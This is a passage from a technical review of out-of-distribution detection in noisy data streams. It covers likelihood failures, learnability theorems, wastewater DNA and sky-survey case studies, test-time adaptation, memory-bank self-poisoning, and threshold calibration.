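Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure scored almost perfectly on small benchmarks but did poorly on large ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers. A detector trained on past noise should therefore work best on noise of the same kind.

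Adding an "other" class had the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the known classes more than bottles and cans did.

Some methods measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not out-of-distribution inputs exist. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as researchers added more in-distribution data.

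Larger models and broader training data helped, but even the largest model tested, trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on the hardest dataset. Some of the largest improvements came when the pre-training data included the kinds of images that counted as out-of-distribution in the test.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate directly the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. In a stream with foreign noise, this estimate would still not separate the noise from the relevant novel cases.

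### Why generative likelihoods fail

Researchers have repeatedly reproduced the failure of likelihood scores described earlier. Generative models learn the density p(x) of their training data, but Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs consistently give higher likelihoods to house numbers and handwritten digits than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

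One reason is that scores based only on p(x), the density of the familiar data, leave out q(x), the density of the foreign data. The best possible ranking uses the ratio q(x)/p(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood p(x) is the optimal score when the foreign data are uniformly distributed, since q(x) is then constant, but real noise is rarely uniform.

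Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a perfect model is not the best detector. The normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and the foreign data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives low likelihoods to values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks larger values as more novel and reaches 92.1%, the best possible result.

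A second reason is that likelihood depends on how varied the out-of-distribution data are. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a 2022 decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

 The decomposition starts from the gap between the average log-likelihoods of normal data P and foreign data Q under a model P_θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

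KL measures how badly the model fits each source, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the source is. Detection works only if the gap is positive. The first term is large when Q is unlike the training data, but if Q consists of very simple images, H(Q) can be low enough to cancel it. A likelihood detector trained on animal photographs may therefore classify blank frames as normal and give its highest novelty scores to static.

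Researchers disagree about what else goes wrong. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) attributes the problem to the difference between density and probability mass. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that distance is about 55, and a sample near the centre would be extremely rare despite its high density. The paper therefore proposes testing whether an input belongs to the "typical set", where samples usually fall. For a single input, this means flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

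Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed this explanation in 2021 and attributed the failures to errors in the fitted models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had found that a more general typicality test worked well where plain likelihood had failed, and concluded that the failures did not clearly show that the model was badly calibrated. The two explanations are compatible, since likelihood can be the wrong test even if the model has errors.

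Li and colleagues point out that whether a point is typical also depends on which property one checks. The centre of the distribution is highly atypical in its distance from the centre, which is 0, but the average of its coordinates is also 0, which is perfectly typical. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance from the centre but has a very atypical average. The normal data don't determine which property matters to the user.

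Another explanation is that low-level detail dominates the likelihood. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that foreign data can lie closer to the peak than normal data in directions where the normal data vary little, and that these directions can dominate the total likelihood. Image quality can have a similar effect on other scores. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector that separated CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 99.9% when the photographs were enlarged, which blurred them. When the portraits were shrunk instead, its AUROC fell to 50.2%. On a noisy stream, a detector like this would mostly flag blurred images.

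These failures rarely appear in tabular data, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

### What the learnability theorems prove

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm that sees only in-distribution samples could detect out-of-distribution data in general. As the sample grows, the algorithm's error must approach the lowest error that its class of models allows. This must hold for every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution sources in a given family, whatever their proportions in the stream.

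If the family contains all possible pairs, no algorithm can succeed except in trivial cases. The proof relies on cases where both sources can produce the same input. The best decision then depends on which source produces that input more often, and in-distribution samples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can fail even when the two sources never produce the same input. This result assumes that the models have limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), can label any input as foreign and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as known.

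The paper also shows that detection is learnable with a large enough neural network if the number of possible inputs is finite. Under some further conditions, the nearest-neighbour score works when a minimum distance separates known from foreign data. The paper leaves open whether detection is feasible when the two are similar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

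In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result and widen the positive ones. They prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the sources don't overlap, the models are unrestricted, and the required sample size may differ from case to case. But detection becomes learnable if there is a fixed gap between the sources, or if they don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

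The theorems rule out a guarantee that detection will work on every stream, but it may still succeed on a particular one. They also treat all foreign data as coming from a single source. So when a gap between familiar and foreign data makes detection learnable, the guarantee covers detecting both the noise and the relevant novel cases, but not telling them apart.

### Foreign DNA in wastewater

One example is a test of METAGENE-1, a model meant to help detect pandemics. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (*METAGENE-1*, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA from US wastewater. The model predicts each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. The novelty score is its average loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse.

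The researchers took 5,000 sequences from each of four sources, cut them to 100 base pairs and flagged those with a loss above 3:

| Source | Average loss | F1 score against wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater training data | 1.24 | – |
| Human genome | 5.22 | 0.94 |
| Mouse genome | 5.38 | 0.91 |
| Random sequences | 5.83 | 0.91 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. By this measure, the detector separated wastewater from everything else well. But human and mouse DNA had losses much closer to those of random letters than to those of the training data. A threshold high enough to exclude most random sequences would also exclude nearly all the human and mouse DNA.

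Human DNA is also expected in sewage. About 2% of the training sequences came from organisms with complex cells, mostly humans, yet human sequences scored as highly foreign. The test included no new pathogen, so it doesn't show where one would rank. Because the test used equal numbers of sequences from each source, an F1 score of 0.94 implies that if the detector caught every human sequence, it also flagged more than a tenth of the ordinary wastewater sequences. That rate would produce an enormous number of false alerts in a real sample.

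After the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 1,600 sequences per data set, each labelled as a human pathogen or not, it outperformed the other genomic models they tested. The labels supplied the information about relevance that the loss lacks, but only for pathogens similar to known ones.

### Artefacts in a sky survey

*Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, 2020) counts what ranked highest in an early search for astronomical anomalies by the SNAD project. The search covered 2.25 million objects in three regions of the sky. The team described each object's changes in brightness with 42 numbers and ran up to four outlier-detection algorithms on each region. Experts then examined the 40 highest-scoring objects from each run, 277 different objects in all.

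The 68% of outliers that were bogus came to 188 objects. Another 66 (24%) were real objects already in catalogues, and 23 (8%) were real and uncatalogued. The last group included four supernova candidates and a flare on a red dwarf star. The share of bogus objects varied widely:

| Region | Outliers examined | Bogus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda galaxy | 101 | 80 | 79% |
| Far from the Milky Way's plane | 113 | 95 | 84% |
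| In the Milky Way's plane | 63 | 13 | 21% |

The survey's software had already screened for false detections, and the team had kept only measurements marked as clean. The remaining artefacts were still unusual enough to dominate two of the three lists. Some looked like real objects. For example, three apparent variable stars were artefacts of a real one nearby and varied with the same period.

The study can't show whether artefacts scored higher than real anomalies overall, because nobody counted either among the millions of lower-ranked objects. It also doesn't explain the low share of artefacts among the outliers in the Milky Way's plane. That region had many large, real variations, and its outliers included 28 known pulsating stars of one type. The team also required at least 500 observations per object there, compared with 100 elsewhere.

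By 2026, the project had concluded that outliers in real data are often artefacts, and that a search should aim for a large fraction of its outliers to be scientifically interesting. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues recommend filtering out artefacts or studying them as a separate class, and building systems around expert feedback. Adding the output of a classifier trained on labelled artefacts as a feature greatly reduced the number of artefacts in the parts of the data where they were most common.

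### When better features or a narrower reference set help

Better features can still separate noise from relevant novelty if the two differ in something the detector can measure. Li and colleagues' experiment with selected feature directions shows how much this can help, but also that choosing the directions requires examples of what to separate. This approach works best when the noise is of a few stable kinds and the relevant cases are at least partly predictable.

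A narrower reference set can remove differences with a known cause. The SNAD team analysed its three regions separately because the telescope observed them at different intervals, which could have made ordinary objects look unusual. Similarly, operators can compare a wildlife photograph only with others from the same camera and time of day. This works when they know the cause of the variation, record it for each input and have enough normal examples for each condition. It doesn't help with a fault that appears for the first time.

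The reference data also need the right level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a normal set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of individual breeds would typically rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. Modeling just "dog" and "cat" is better for finding other species, but finding new breeds requires the finer distinction.

Ignoring a feature that reacts to noise can also hide discoveries. In the SNAD data, a satellite crossing the image could produce a single sharp jump in brightness. A detector that ignored such jumps would raise fewer false alerts but might miss a brief flare on a red dwarf.

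## How thresholds and self-updating detectors fail on a noisy stream

A threshold set before deployment may not suit the stream, so some detectors reset it from recent inputs. Others also update the model or the stored examples that produce the score. These are forms of test-time adaptation, in which a model or detector is updated from the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. This lets a detector follow changes in lighting, equipment or the mix of inputs. But the detector has to learn from its own predictions about which inputs are normal, and those predictions can be badly wrong when one kind of input dominates the stream.

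### Thresholds that split recent scores in two

A common way to set a threshold from the stream is to assume that recent scores form two groups, one of known inputs and one of noise, and to look for the cut between them. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, use a rule of this kind from an earlier method called OWTTT. It keeps the last 512 scores and picks the cut λ that makes the two groups as compact as possible:

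$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda\,\big[\text{Var}(S \mid S > \lambda) + \text{Var}(S \mid S \le \lambda)\big]$$

S is a confidence score, so inputs that score above the threshold count as known and those below it as noise. When the scores form two separate clusters of similar size, the threshold falls in the gap between them.

The rule always splits the scores into two groups, even if there is only one. Suppose all the scores follow a single bell curve with a variance of 1. A cut far out in either tail leaves almost everything in one group, and the two variances add up to nearly 1. A cut through the middle gives two halves with a variance of 0.36 each. Their total of 0.73 is the lowest possible, so the rule cuts there and labels half of the inputs as noise, although they all come from the same source.

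Adding a few real outliers doesn't help. In the running example, suppose that 999,900 inputs form this bell curve and the 100 relevant novel cases lie six standard deviations from its centre. Cutting in the gap gives a total variance of at least 1, while cutting through the middle of the curve gives about 0.73, so the rule would choose the middle and raise about 500,000 alerts a day. In practice, about 95% of windows of 512 inputs would contain no relevant novel case.

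Cao and colleagues showed the effect on real images using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which can sort images into any list of classes given only their names. A known image counted as correct only if it passed the threshold and got the right label. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 53.4% of known images were correct when half of the stream was noise, but 47.7% were correct when there was no noise. On a collection of car models, removing the noise lowered the figure from 52.7% to 39.0%. The model didn't change between these tests, so the loss came from the threshold, which rejected more known images when there was no noise to separate from them.

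On streams that were half noise, the adaptive rule did better on average for the unmodified CLIP model than any fixed threshold between 0.1 and 0.9.

### What noise does to a model that updates itself

Tent is one of the simplest adaptation methods. It adjusts a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features, so that its predictions become more confident. This can help when the inputs belong to known classes but appear under new conditions, such as blurred photographs of dogs. If the input is noise, the same update makes the network more confident that the noise belongs to a known class.

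Cao and colleagues measured the damage by running each method in three ways: updating only on images that belonged to the known classes, updating on images that passed the adaptive threshold, and updating on everything. Only the second is realistic in practice, because nobody knows the true classes in advance. The known images came from CIFAR-10 and the noise from four other collections, including house numbers and textures. Anything outside the ten known classes counted as noise, so the tests contained no relevant novel cases.

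The table gives the harmonic mean of the percentage of known images classified correctly and the percentage of noise rejected, which is high only if both are high. The CLIP model scored 86.47 without any updates.

| Method | Updates on true known images | Updates on images that pass the threshold | Updates on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 89.34 | 77.78 | 69.41 |
| SoTTA | 89.71 | 86.88 | 85.50 |
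| TPT | 88.20 | 85.72 | 80.92 |

Tent, SoTTA and TPT all beat the frozen model when they learned only from known images. In realistic use, Tent fell almost nine points below the frozen model. SoTTA, which stores inputs and learns only from those the model is most confident about, stayed slightly above it. TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image and then resets it, so its errors don't accumulate, but it still did a little worse than the frozen model.

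Tent's average combines a gain on known images, where accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.7%, with a loss on noise, where the share rejected fell from 91.1% to 70.2%. When the noise consisted of house numbers, that share fell from 98.4% to 52.9%. Anyone who checked only accuracy on known classes would have missed this loss.

A small amount of noise can do this because it has a large effect on each update. The gradient measures how strongly an input changes the model's parameters, and noise often produced gradients about ten times as large as those of known images. Cao and colleagues describe three stages. At first the threshold filters out most of the noise, but the few noise images that pass change the model a lot. The model then becomes more confident about noise in general, so more of it passes the threshold and enters the updates. Finally, the gradients shrink because the model has fitted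 the noise and can barely distinguish it from known images.

The contrast between clean and noisy streams was even sharper when Tent updated after every image instead of every 64. On a stream without noise, this raised accuracy from 78.0% to 91.8%. On a stream that was half noise, the model rejected only 7.5% of the noise.

The share of noise also matters. The next table shows the same harmonic mean on CIFAR-10, except for the first row, which shows accuracy on known images because there was no noise to reject. AdaND, Cao and colleagues' own method, trains a separate noise detector.

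| Share of noise | Frozen CLIP | Tent | SoTTA | TPT | AdaND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| 25% | 86.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| 75% | 86.4 | 42.9 | 73.6 | 85.7 | 92.2 |

Tent and SoTTA did better than the frozen model with 25% noise but much worse with 75%, where Tent rejected only 30% of the noise. On ImageNet, Tent's score dropped from 63.4 at 25% noise to 45.9 at 75%, while the frozen model's rose slightly, from 63.7 to 65.5. The running example has 90% noise, more than any of these tests, so a method that looks useful at 25% could easily do harm there.

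### Methods that filter out unknown inputs

Open-set test-time adaptation is the name for adaptation on streams that include unknown classes. Its methods mostly try to identify the unknown inputs and keep them out of the updates. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...*, tested how well this works. Their known inputs were ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur, and their unknown inputs were equally damaged photographs of related classes that ImageNet lacks. They varied the unknown share of each batch:

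| Method | Accuracy on known classes at 25% / 50% / 75% unknown | AUROC at 25% / 50% / 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 18.2 / 18.2 / 18.2 | 43.5 / 43.5 / 43.5 |
| Tent | 7.2 / 5.6 / 4.0 | 45.2 / 42.7 / 39.2 |
| SAR | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.4 | 41.4 / 41.0 / 43.8 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 38.3 / 35.0 | 43.8 / 43.0 / 41.9 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 35.5 / 32.4 | 47.2 / 50.1 / 53.6 |

Every adaptive method classified known images less accurately as the unknown share grew. At a 75% unknown share, OSTTA and UniEnt were still about twice as accurate as the model without updates. But no method in the table distinguished known from unknown images much better than guessing, and most did worse, because the network often scored the damaged known images as more unusual than the unknown ones. The paper states that all the detection measures got worse with more unknown inputs, but UniEnt's AUROC improved.

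The filters were unreliable even on an easier test, where the known inputs were damaged CIFAR-10 photographs and the unknown ones were house numbers. SAR, which skips inputs with very uncertain predictions, caught only 9% of the house numbers. UniEnt caught 77%, but after filtering it classified only 68.5% of the known images correctly, compared with about 85% when it rejected nothing.

Batch normalisation, a common type of network layer, may cause part of the damage. It rescales features using the average and spread of the current batch, so noise changes how the network processes the known inputs in the same batch. In a network with batch normalisation, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% as the share of unknown inputs rose from 25% to 75%. In a network with layer normalisation, which treats each input separately, it stayed between 53.7% and 55.6%. The two networks also had different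 architectures, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

Li and Shelhamer also sent unknown images in separate batches, placing one, two or three unknown batches between known ones. They conclude that the methods are very sensitive to mixed batches but hardly affected by separate ones, though their results support this only weakly. With one unknown batch per known batch, 50% of the images are unknown, and OSTTA's accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 38.3% when the same share was mixed into the batches. With three, the share is 75%, and its accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 35.0% for mixed batches. UniEnt's results were just as close. For these two methods, the overall share of unknown data seems to matter more than whether it is mixed with known data.

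UniEnt does more than skip the inputs it judges unknown. It makes the model less confident about them, while making it more confident about inputs it judges known. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, build on this idea with a method called UAPA. It decides which inputs are unknown by combining two scores:

$$S(x) = \lambda\,S_{\text{proto}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{unc}}(x)$$

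S_proto uses a frozen copy of the original model to measure how far the input's features are from the closest known class. S_unc measures the updated model's uncertainty, rescaled so that the least uncertain input in each batch gets 0 and the most uncertain gets nearly 1. λ sets the balance between the two scores.

UAPA reached an AUROC of 96.2% with damaged CIFAR-10 photographs as known inputs and house numbers as unknown ones, compared with 92.2% for UniEnt and 67.8% for Tent. With a 200-class version of ImageNet and unknown photographs of related classes, it reached only 67.5% on one network and 52.9% on another. The rescaling could also be a weakness on a noisy stream, because some inputs get an uncertainty score close to 0 even in a batch of pure noise, just as the adaptive threshold still finds two groups. Only the frozen model's score can then show that the whole batch is foreign.

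### A separate noise detector

Cao and colleagues concluded that one model should not both adapt to the stream and detect noise. Their method, AdaND, leaves CLIP frozen and trains a single linear layer on CLIP's image features as a noise detector. The frozen model labels the training images, marking those that score above the adaptive threshold as known and those below it as noise. The detector updates after every 128 items, and after ten updates its output replaces the frozen model's for detecting noise.

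On ImageNet with 50% noise, this raised the harmonic mean from 64.8 to 73.1. It took 0.127 seconds per image, compared with 0.113 for the frozen model.

When Cao and colleagues trained the detector on its own output instead of the frozen labels, results improved on some data sets, but on ImageNet with 50% noise the harmonic mean dropped to 41.3. They attribute the drop to errors that build up as the detector learns from its earlier mistakes.

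AdaND also needs artificial noise to work well on clean streams. If every image is known, the adaptive threshold still labels many of them as noise, and the detector learns to reproduce this meaningless split. On a clean ImageNet stream, accuracy fell to 37.5%, ten points below the frozen model. Cao and colleagues fixed this by adding an image of random static after every eight inputs, so that the stream always contains a real second group for the threshold to separate. Accuracy rose to 64.0%. Other kinds of artificial noise worked about as well.

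This fix makes the detector reject less noise when the real noise is harder to recognise. On NINCO, a more difficult collection of foreign images, AdaND rejected 78.0% of the noise without the added static but only 55.7% with it, compared with 71.9% for the frozen model. Static looks so unlike any photograph that it probably shifts the threshold away from noise that resembles the known classes.

Static also addresses only one kind of imbalance. If nearly all of the stream is noise, the known group is missing, and more noise cannot replace it. Adding stored examples of known classes might, but Cao and colleagues tested nothing above 75% noise. The detector would also learn to reject the relevant novel cases in the running example, because its training data labels everything foreign as noise.

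In *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DDE, a successor to AdaND that needs no training during use. They criticise AdaND for needing many images before it works well, for relying on CLIP's text descriptions to classify images that look unlike them, and for slowing down inference. They disagree on speed with Cao and colleagues, who had measured a delay of about 13%.

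DDE stores images that look clearly known or clearly foreign. From the known ones, it estimates two Gaussian distributions for each class. One describes images for which the class was CLIP's first choice, and the other describes images for which it was the second choice, which are easy to confuse with members of the class. An image gets a high score for a class if it fits the first distribution and not the second.

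To detect noise, DDE searches a long list of words unrelated to the known classes and keeps those that match the stored foreign images much better than the stored known ones. An image that resembles these words more than the class names is probably noise. On ImageNet, DDE improved the harmonic mean by 3.7 points. It picks the images to store using the original word list, so its choice of words doesn't affect which images it learns from next. But it still separates known images from noise with an adaptive threshold, so a stream dominated by one group could cause the same problem.

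### Memory banks that fill with the wrong examples

In the opposite kind of stream, the background is familiar and outliers are rare, as in the particle detectors at CERN that treat ordinary collisions as normal. Some detectors for such streams store inputs that looked like outliers in a memory bank, called a dictionary, and give a new input a higher novelty score if it resembles the stored ones.

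The weak point is how inputs get into the bank. Typical methods add a fixed fraction of every batch to the bank, choosing the inputs with the highest scores. If a batch contains no outliers, they add the oddest normal inputs. Similar normal inputs then get higher scores, which makes them more likely to enter the bank later. In the running example, each batch has 64 inputs, and only about one batch in 157 contains a relevant novel case.

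Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives a mathematical account of this process. Let ρ be the bank's impurity, the share of its contents that are really normal. The model assumes that the probability that a newly admitted input is wrong rises in a straight line with ρ:

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

Here a is the error rate when the bank is clean, and b measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. If new admissions make up a share γ of the bank, the impurity changes on average by

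$$\gamma\,(a + b\rho - \rho)$$

It stops changing when the admissions contain the same share of errors as the bank, which gives the equilibrium

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

If a = 0.04, 4% of admissions to a clean bank are wrong. With b = 0.5, impurity settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.5) = 8%, half from those clean-bank errors and half from feedback. With b = 0.95, it settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.95) = 80%, even though the detector was equally accurate with a clean bank. If the formula gives more than 100%, or if b is 1 or more, the bank fills entirely with normal inputs.

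Balachandran tested the model on 96 combinations of data sets and networks, covering photographs, text and scanned documents. Outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived at random times or in bursts. A straight line fitted the error rate very closely in nearly every case. Pooling all the admissions gave a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which puts the equilibrium at about 91%.

The separate results for each outlier share change the interpretation, however:

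| Outlier share | a | b | Equilibrium impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Feedback is strong when outliers are common, but then the bank stays fairly clean. When outliers are very rare, at 1% of the stream, feedback hardly matters and the fixed admission quota is the bigger problem. The method has to admit something from every batch, and there is usually nothing worth admitting, so the bank fills with normal inputs. Balachandran points out this difference in an appendix, although the paper's title and main argument emphasise the feedback.

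In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, these banks reduced AUROC by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, the average loss was 11.4 points. With 1% outliers arriving in bursts, all 96 combinations got worse, one of them by 41 points. Larger quotas did more damage. In a smaller test, the average loss rose from 8 points when the method admitted 5% of each batch to 37 points when it admitted half.

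A bank of normal-looking inputs did much better, losing only 2.6 points on average. This makes sense because almost everything in such a stream really is normal. The same bank would be much riskier in a stream where 90% of the inputs are noise from outside the known classes.

The theory also predicts the outlier share at which a bank becomes mostly impure. The prediction was within a factor of about three of the observed value in all 96 cases. This is a fairly loose test because the experiments used only four outlier shares.

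### A gate based on frozen examples

To determine whether an input enters the bank, Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares it with a frozen reserve of normal examples collected before deployment. The bank's contents don't affect this decision, so past errors can't cause new ones. WARDEN also has no quota, so it doesn't have to admit anything from a batch, which probably matters more when outliers are rare.

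For each input, WARDEN calculates p, roughly the share of reserve examples that score at least as high (a conformal p-value). It converts this into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9), which is large when p is small. To admit k inputs from a batch of 64, it requires each of them to have

$$e \ge \frac{64}{0.1\,k} = \frac{640}{k}$$

This rule keeps the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch at or below 10%. With a reserve of 1,500 examples, the theory also guarantees an average of at most 0.62 wrong admissions per batch, whatever the bank already contains, with 95% confidence over the choice of reserve. In the main experiments, impurity never exceeded 11.1% with the gate, but rose above 90% without it.

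The gate would be too strict to be much use in the running example. With 1,500 reserve examples, p can't be lower than 1/1,501, so e can't exceed about 72, and the condition then requires k to be at least nine. WARDEN therefore admits either at least nine inputs from a batch or none, and nine are enough only if they all score above the entire reserve. A burst of outliers can meet this condition, but a single relevant novel case would never get into the bank on its own. A larger reserve would relax this limit.

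Even where the gate worked, the bank didn't improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen score, so its AUROC is the same as without a bank. The median gain in recall from comparing new inputs with the stored outliers was zero. WARDEN also divides its allowance of false alerts between the frozen score and the bank. Giving the whole allowance to the frozen score would have increased recall by a median of 11 percentage points. Balachandran acknowledges this and presents the gate as a safety measure. On these data, leaving out the bank would have been a simpler way to prevent contamination.

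The guarantee also holds against an attacker who controls the outliers but not the normal inputs. In one test, Balachandran moved the outliers' features closer and closer to those of normal examples. The bank stayed clean and false alerts did not increase, but recall fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

### Correcting the threshold without labels

A frozen detector can also fail because the normal inputs may change. Balachandran set thresholds on training data to give a false-positive rate of 10%, but the average rate on the test data was 19.4%. The features of normal inputs varied more in the test data than in the training data. Correcting for a shift in their average closed none of the gap. Correcting for both the average and the spread closed about 75% of it with the true test values, but only about 38% with values estimated from the stream. If the running example's 5% rate rose by the same factor,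 false alerts would increase from about 50,000 to 97,000 a day.

The obvious solution is to set the threshold on the stream itself, but the stream contains outliers. Balachandran's calibration method, CDC, allows for them. Suppose outliers make up a share π of the stream and the permitted false-positive rate is α. Even if every alert were a normal input, the false-positive rate could not be higher than the share of the stream that raises alerts divided by 1 − π. CDC therefore chooses a threshold that lets only a share

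$$\alpha\,(1-\hat{\pi})$$

of recent inputs raise an alert, where π̂ is a cautious estimate of π. With α = 0.10 and π̂ = 0.05, that share is 9.5%. If the true π is also 5%, the false-positive rate is at most 0.095/0.95 = 10%. The method makes the threshold slightly stricter still, to allow for the limited number of inputs in the sample.

To estimate π, CDC compares the stream with old normal examples and finds the share of inputs with a p-value above one half. In a stream of unchanged normal inputs, this share would be about half. If it is only 46%, CDC estimates that 1 − 0.46/0.5 = 8% of inputs are outliers, then adds a safety margin. When normal inputs have become more unusual than the old examples, fewer have high p-values and the estimate is too high. The threshold is then stricter than necessary, which lowers recall but doesn't add false alerts. The estimate can be too low if many outliers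 look completely ordinary. Users worried about this can instead use the highest outlier share they want to guard against.

Balachandran ran CDC on 1,695 streams in which the old threshold had produced clearly too many false alerts. CDC's false-positive rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. Its median recall was 67% of what a threshold set with correct labels would have achieved. It limited false alerts equally well in bursty streams, even though these break the theory's assumption that inputs are independent.

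However, CDC does not make alerts precise. In the running example, a 10% false-positive rate would still mean almost 100,000 false alerts a day. When noise lies outside the known classes, the guarantee covers only known inputs, so it does not limit how many alerts are noise.

### Why drift and contamination look the same

CDC loses recall partly because it is cautious and partly because no method can avoid some loss in the worst case. Balachandran proves this with two imaginary streams:

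- In the drift stream, there are no outliers, but normal inputs have changed and now get high scores more often.
- In the contaminated stream, normal inputs have not changed, but a share π of the stream consists of outliers. Their scores follow the same distribution as the highest-scoring fraction α of normal inputs.

With the right amount of drift, the two streams have exactly the same distribution of scores. A method without labels must then treat them the same way. To be safe in the drift stream, where every alert is false, it can raise alerts on at most a share α of the inputs.

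Now take the contaminated stream with α = 0.10 and π = 0.05. The high-scoring region contains all of the outliers, which are 5% of the stream, and a tenth of the normal inputs, which are another 9.5%. Together they make up 14.5%, but only 10% may raise alerts. Outliers and normal inputs in this region have the same distribution of scores, so the method can catch at most 0.10/0.145 = 69% of the outliers. In general, the maximum recall is

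$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With correct labels, a threshold could catch every outlier and still meet the limit on false alerts. For α = 0.10, the ceiling is 92% when outliers make up 1% of the stream and 53% when they make up 10%.

This is a worst case, and real outliers may be much easier to separate. CDC's median of 67% doesn't show that it is nearly optimal, even though it is close to the 69% ceiling. Balachandran notes that the test outliers were easier than those in the proof, and that the safety margins caused some of the lost recall.

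Even when outliers are rare, the ceiling restricts recall at useful false-positive rates. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier and α is 10%, the maximum recall is 99.9%, but a detector with that many false alerts is nearly useless. Reaching 50% precision with high recall would require a false-positive rate of around one in 10,000, and at that rate the ceiling falls to about 50%.

Labels can resolve the ambiguity, and sometimes a few are enough. In the example with 5% outliers, about a third of the alerts in the contaminated stream would be real outliers, compared with none in the drift stream. A reviewer who checked ten alerts from the contaminated stream would find at least one outlier more than 98% of the time. If one input in 10,000 were an outlier and α were still 10%, about one alert in 1,000 would be real, and reviewers would have to check about 3,000 alerts for a 95% chance of finding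 one.

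## Describing the noise so that it can be removed

To separate noise from relevant novel cases, a detector needs a description of the noise as well as of the known cases, and a stream that is mostly noise supplies plenty of examples. In the running example, a team that labels 1,000 random inputs gets about 900 pieces of noise and has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a relevant novel case. The team can use the noise examples to add an extra class to a classifier, or to build a chain of filters, a background model or a statistical test.

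### A class for noise

The simplest option is to give the classifier an extra output for noise. The classifier trains on labelled known cases and labelled noise, and the system drops any input whose noise probability is above a threshold. Only the remaining inputs then need a novelty score.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared an extra class with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about noise. The loss function for outlier exposure is

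$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct label y. The second, weighted by λ, is lowest when the network gives all C known classes the same probability.

The known inputs were photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The training noise was 1,600 pictures of unrelated things. Shah then tested the detectors on three other collections and measured AUROC:

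| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no noise examples | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
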